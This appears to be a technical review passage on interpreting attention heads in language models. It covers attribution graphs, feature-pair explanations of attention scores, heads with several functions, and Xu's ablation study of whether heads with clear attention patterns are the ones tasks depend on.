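Freezing the attention pattern of a head like B loses nothing about how the text affects the output, because the pattern would have been the same anyway. Freezing an induction head's pattern removes the central step. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt".

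The same thing happens when the model has to choose whether World War II ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. The graph connects the letter B, which labels 1945, to the answer "B", without showing why the model chose it. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

Freezing attention can also make a word look unimportant. "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, but the researchers suspect that it matters mainly by changing where heads attend.

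Later work has kept the restriction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects are exact but leave out how features change attention patterns. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, also treats attention as constant and leaves explaining it to future work.

### Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues address the gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual-stream vector at each token as a sum of features. Ignoring bias and error terms, the score is then

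score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ)

Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the activity and vector of feature i at the reading token, and bⱼ and gⱼ are those of feature j at the token it may read. W combines the head's query and key matrices. 100 active features at each token would give 10,000 pairs, so the researchers examine the largest contributions. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

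On the World War II question, the heads that select the answer respond to "correct answer" features at 1945, and respond more strongly when features at the reading token indicate that a multiple-choice answer comes next. Weakening the "correct answer" features at 1945 and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. How the model recognised 1945 as correct remained unclear because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

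In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Similar features at "banana" feed into both answers, but different heads carry them. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another when they don't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". An analyst who froze the attention patterns would see "banana" supporting opposite answers but miss the comparison that decided between them.

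The method explains attention scores rather than attention weights, which also depend on the scores of other tokens. With two tokens, one with a score of 5 gets over 99% of the attention if the other has a score of 0, but half if the other also has a score of 5. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the competing scores, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

The analysis also leaves out position, which is a serious gap for studying positional heads. In the "Aunt Sally" example, some heads carry information from "Aunt" to the next token, "Sally". Their attention scores seem to come mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" matching "title preceding name" features at "Aunt". The same heads might attend to the previous token even without a name or a title, although these matches make the attention look content-based. We can't tell from the feature pairs whether they do, because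 RoPE can make a head favour a distance without any positional feature in the residual stream.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for competition between tokens. They remove small parts of what earlier components wrote, recalculating the whole row of attention weights each time, until the head no longer attends strongly to the chosen token. The parts they had to remove are the signals that caused the attention.

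They applied this to sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names, along the lines of "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a bottle to". The next word should be the other name, in this case "Mary". In GPT-2 small, head 9 of layer 9 helps find the right name, whichever name comes first. But the signals that direct it differ so much between the two orders that their cosine similarity is negative. When the right name comes second, the head relies on a signal that seems to mark the second item of a pair. When it comes first, the signals are more general cues about sentence structure. These descriptions are tentative, since a language model wrote them and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed a statistical test of whether their description fitted.

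If a researcher used only one order of names, the right name would appear in nearly the same place every time. The head's attention could then look positional, even though its routing depends on how the sentence presents the names.

### The line-width head and its other functions

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for examining one head's attention across a broad sample of text. They used it on heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had previously studied on particular tasks.

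One of these heads helps the model work out how wide the lines are in text with regular line breaks. On a line break, it attends to the previous one. On other text, Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours:

| Text | Reading token | Token the head attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Regular lines | A line break | The previous line break |
| The year 1776 | "776" | "1" |
| "interpretability" | "ability" | "interpret" |

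In the last two rows, the head attends to the previous token. If a researcher tested it only on years and long words, it would look like a previous-token head. If every line in the test texts had ten tokens, including the line break, the head would always attend ten tokens back from every line break. Neither fixed pattern would describe how the head behaves on ordinary text.

The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that the behaviours are distinct functions. In the simplest one, the head unexpectedly attends strongly only for years up to 1986, even though the model splits all years from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. The researchers found this limit only by trying different years in the same prompt, because neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed it.

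*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studied line breaking in the same model, had already found that wider testing could reveal unexpected attention. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks sections in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of the next line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and those with the strongest effects were mainly used in code or as separators.

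### A broader rule, and one that is hard to see

The head that selects multiple-choice answers does much more than that task suggested, but its other uses seem related. None of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. It also helps the model label the sentiment of a text and follow a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it finds content that earlier layers have marked as relevant to what comes next, and copies it.

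The head's activity does not form separate clusters. Features that are almost unrelated in the residual stream become similar after passing through its key matrix, as if they were all signs of relevant content. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general function, but they have checked only a few examples and don't have a precise description to test.

Almost all of this head's text-dependent computation is in selecting which token to attend to. It always does much the same thing with the token it finds, so freezing its attention would preserve that simple step but leave out the selection, which is the interesting part.

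A third head shows that even a very accurate test on artificial sentences can give an incomplete account of what a head does. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was in another country. In 98% of the sentences, the head at the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. But in ordinary text, many examples did not clearly fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

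In one puzzling example, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had added information about Zambia to the vector at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The head was apparently responding to a mismatch between countries, which could not be seen from the word "a" alone. When they substituted the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so the mismatch explains only part of the original attention.

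These heads show two ways a narrow test can mislead. The test leaves out some of the line-width head's functions, and it covers only one case of the answer-selection head's more general function. Either head could look stable on a fixed template, but storing the attention pattern from that template could break the head on other text.

### Remaining obstacles to interpreting attention

Luger and colleagues would like to split attention layers into simple units, as transcoders do for MLP layers. They describe four obstacles:

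- *Too few known examples.* Researchers don't yet know what the units of attention generally look like. They also usually study one pair of tokens at a time, which misses rules such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". Gemma's apostrophe head follows a rule of this kind.
- *Several functions in one head.* The line-width head is a clear case. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing such a head disrupts all its functions at once, so the result shows that the head matters but not why.
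- *One function across several heads.* Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed case in a real language model where the function is hidden in the individual heads.
- *Functions that combine many matches.* A head's score can add up many independent comparisons between the query and the key. After "Aunt Mary Sue" and a second "Aunt Mary", Kamath and colleagues found one match for the token after "Mary" and a separate one for the name of an aunt. A head that depends on dozens of such matches may have no short description, even if it has only one function.

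Another approach is to train the model to use less attention, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did with a GPT-2 model. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the total attribution, compared with more than 40 in the ordinary model. Over ten prompts, the retrained model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90%. This makes the graphs smaller, but they describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

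### Do tasks depend on the heads with the clearest patterns?

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether a head's attention pattern shows that a task depends on it. The study, a follow-up to *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, covers four tasks:

- naming the person who receives an object
- completing a date range with a later year
- continuing a sequence such as the days of the week
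- recalling which of two people lives in which city

Xu used three models, each with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE 1B-7B sends each token through 8 of 64 MLPs. For each task, Xu selected heads with a suitable attention pattern, such as strong attention to the right name, and replaced each head's output with its average over the prompts. In many of these tests, Xu also replaced the outputs of ten random sets of heads from the same layers in the same way.

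Xu separately tested the heads that attended to the previous token at least 100 times as strongly as a baseline. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, after Xu averaged these heads' outputs.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Give a later year | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Recall the city | −6 | −32 | −38 |

Heads with the same clear positional pattern can thus be essential, irrelevant or harmful. The 26-point increase calls for some caution, because averaging the heads' outputs may only have made words that were not names less likely. OLMoE almost always gave the right name a higher score than the other name, but its accuracy was only 59% because it often gave the highest score to a word that was not a name.

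The 82-point drop in Pythia shows that heads with nearly fixed routing can be crucial because of the information they carry. Xu averaged the heads' whole outputs, which removes the information in the current prompt's values. Averaging only the attention patterns would leave a pure previous-token head working normally, so the drop doesn't mean that the model needs routing that responds to the text.

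A clear content-based pattern is no better at predicting how averaging a head's outputs will affect accuracy. In Pythia, the head with the strongest preference for the right name gave it about 20 times as much attention as the other name, but averaging the outputs of the five heads with the strongest preferences raised accuracy by 7 points. In OLMoE, the strongest preference was only about 8 times as much attention, but the same intervention lowered accuracy by 18 points. Doing this to random heads lowered it by an average of 0.5 points.

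Xu concludes that Pythia's name-attending heads only reflect an answer computed in earlier layers. But they may also serve as a backup. Averaging the heads that attend to the wrong name, which normally help suppress it, lowered accuracy by 33 points, while averaging both groups together lowered it by 53 points.

On the city task, averaging the five heads that Xu selected in Pythia raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. These heads only weakly favored the right city, giving it 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one, and four of them were mainly attention sinks. When Xu excluded such heads and selected five others, averaging the new five lowered accuracy by 16 points, as one would expect if they help with the task.

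Excluding attention sinks did not work in OLMo. Xu classified 78% of its heads as attending mainly to the first token, compared with 54% in Pythia. All five heads selected for the city task in OLMo were in this group, but averaging each of three of them individually lowered accuracy by 6 to 17 points.

Xu reports that no two of the twelve task-model combinations depend most on the same type of head to a similar degree. That seems too strong, because previous-token heads matter most on the city task in both OLMo and OLMoE, with losses of 32 and 38 points. These heads also have the largest effect in OLMoE on the date and sequence tasks, so Xu suggests that models with alternative MLP networks rely especially on positional heads. This is still a guess, because the study includes only one such model and the difference on the date task is about one point.
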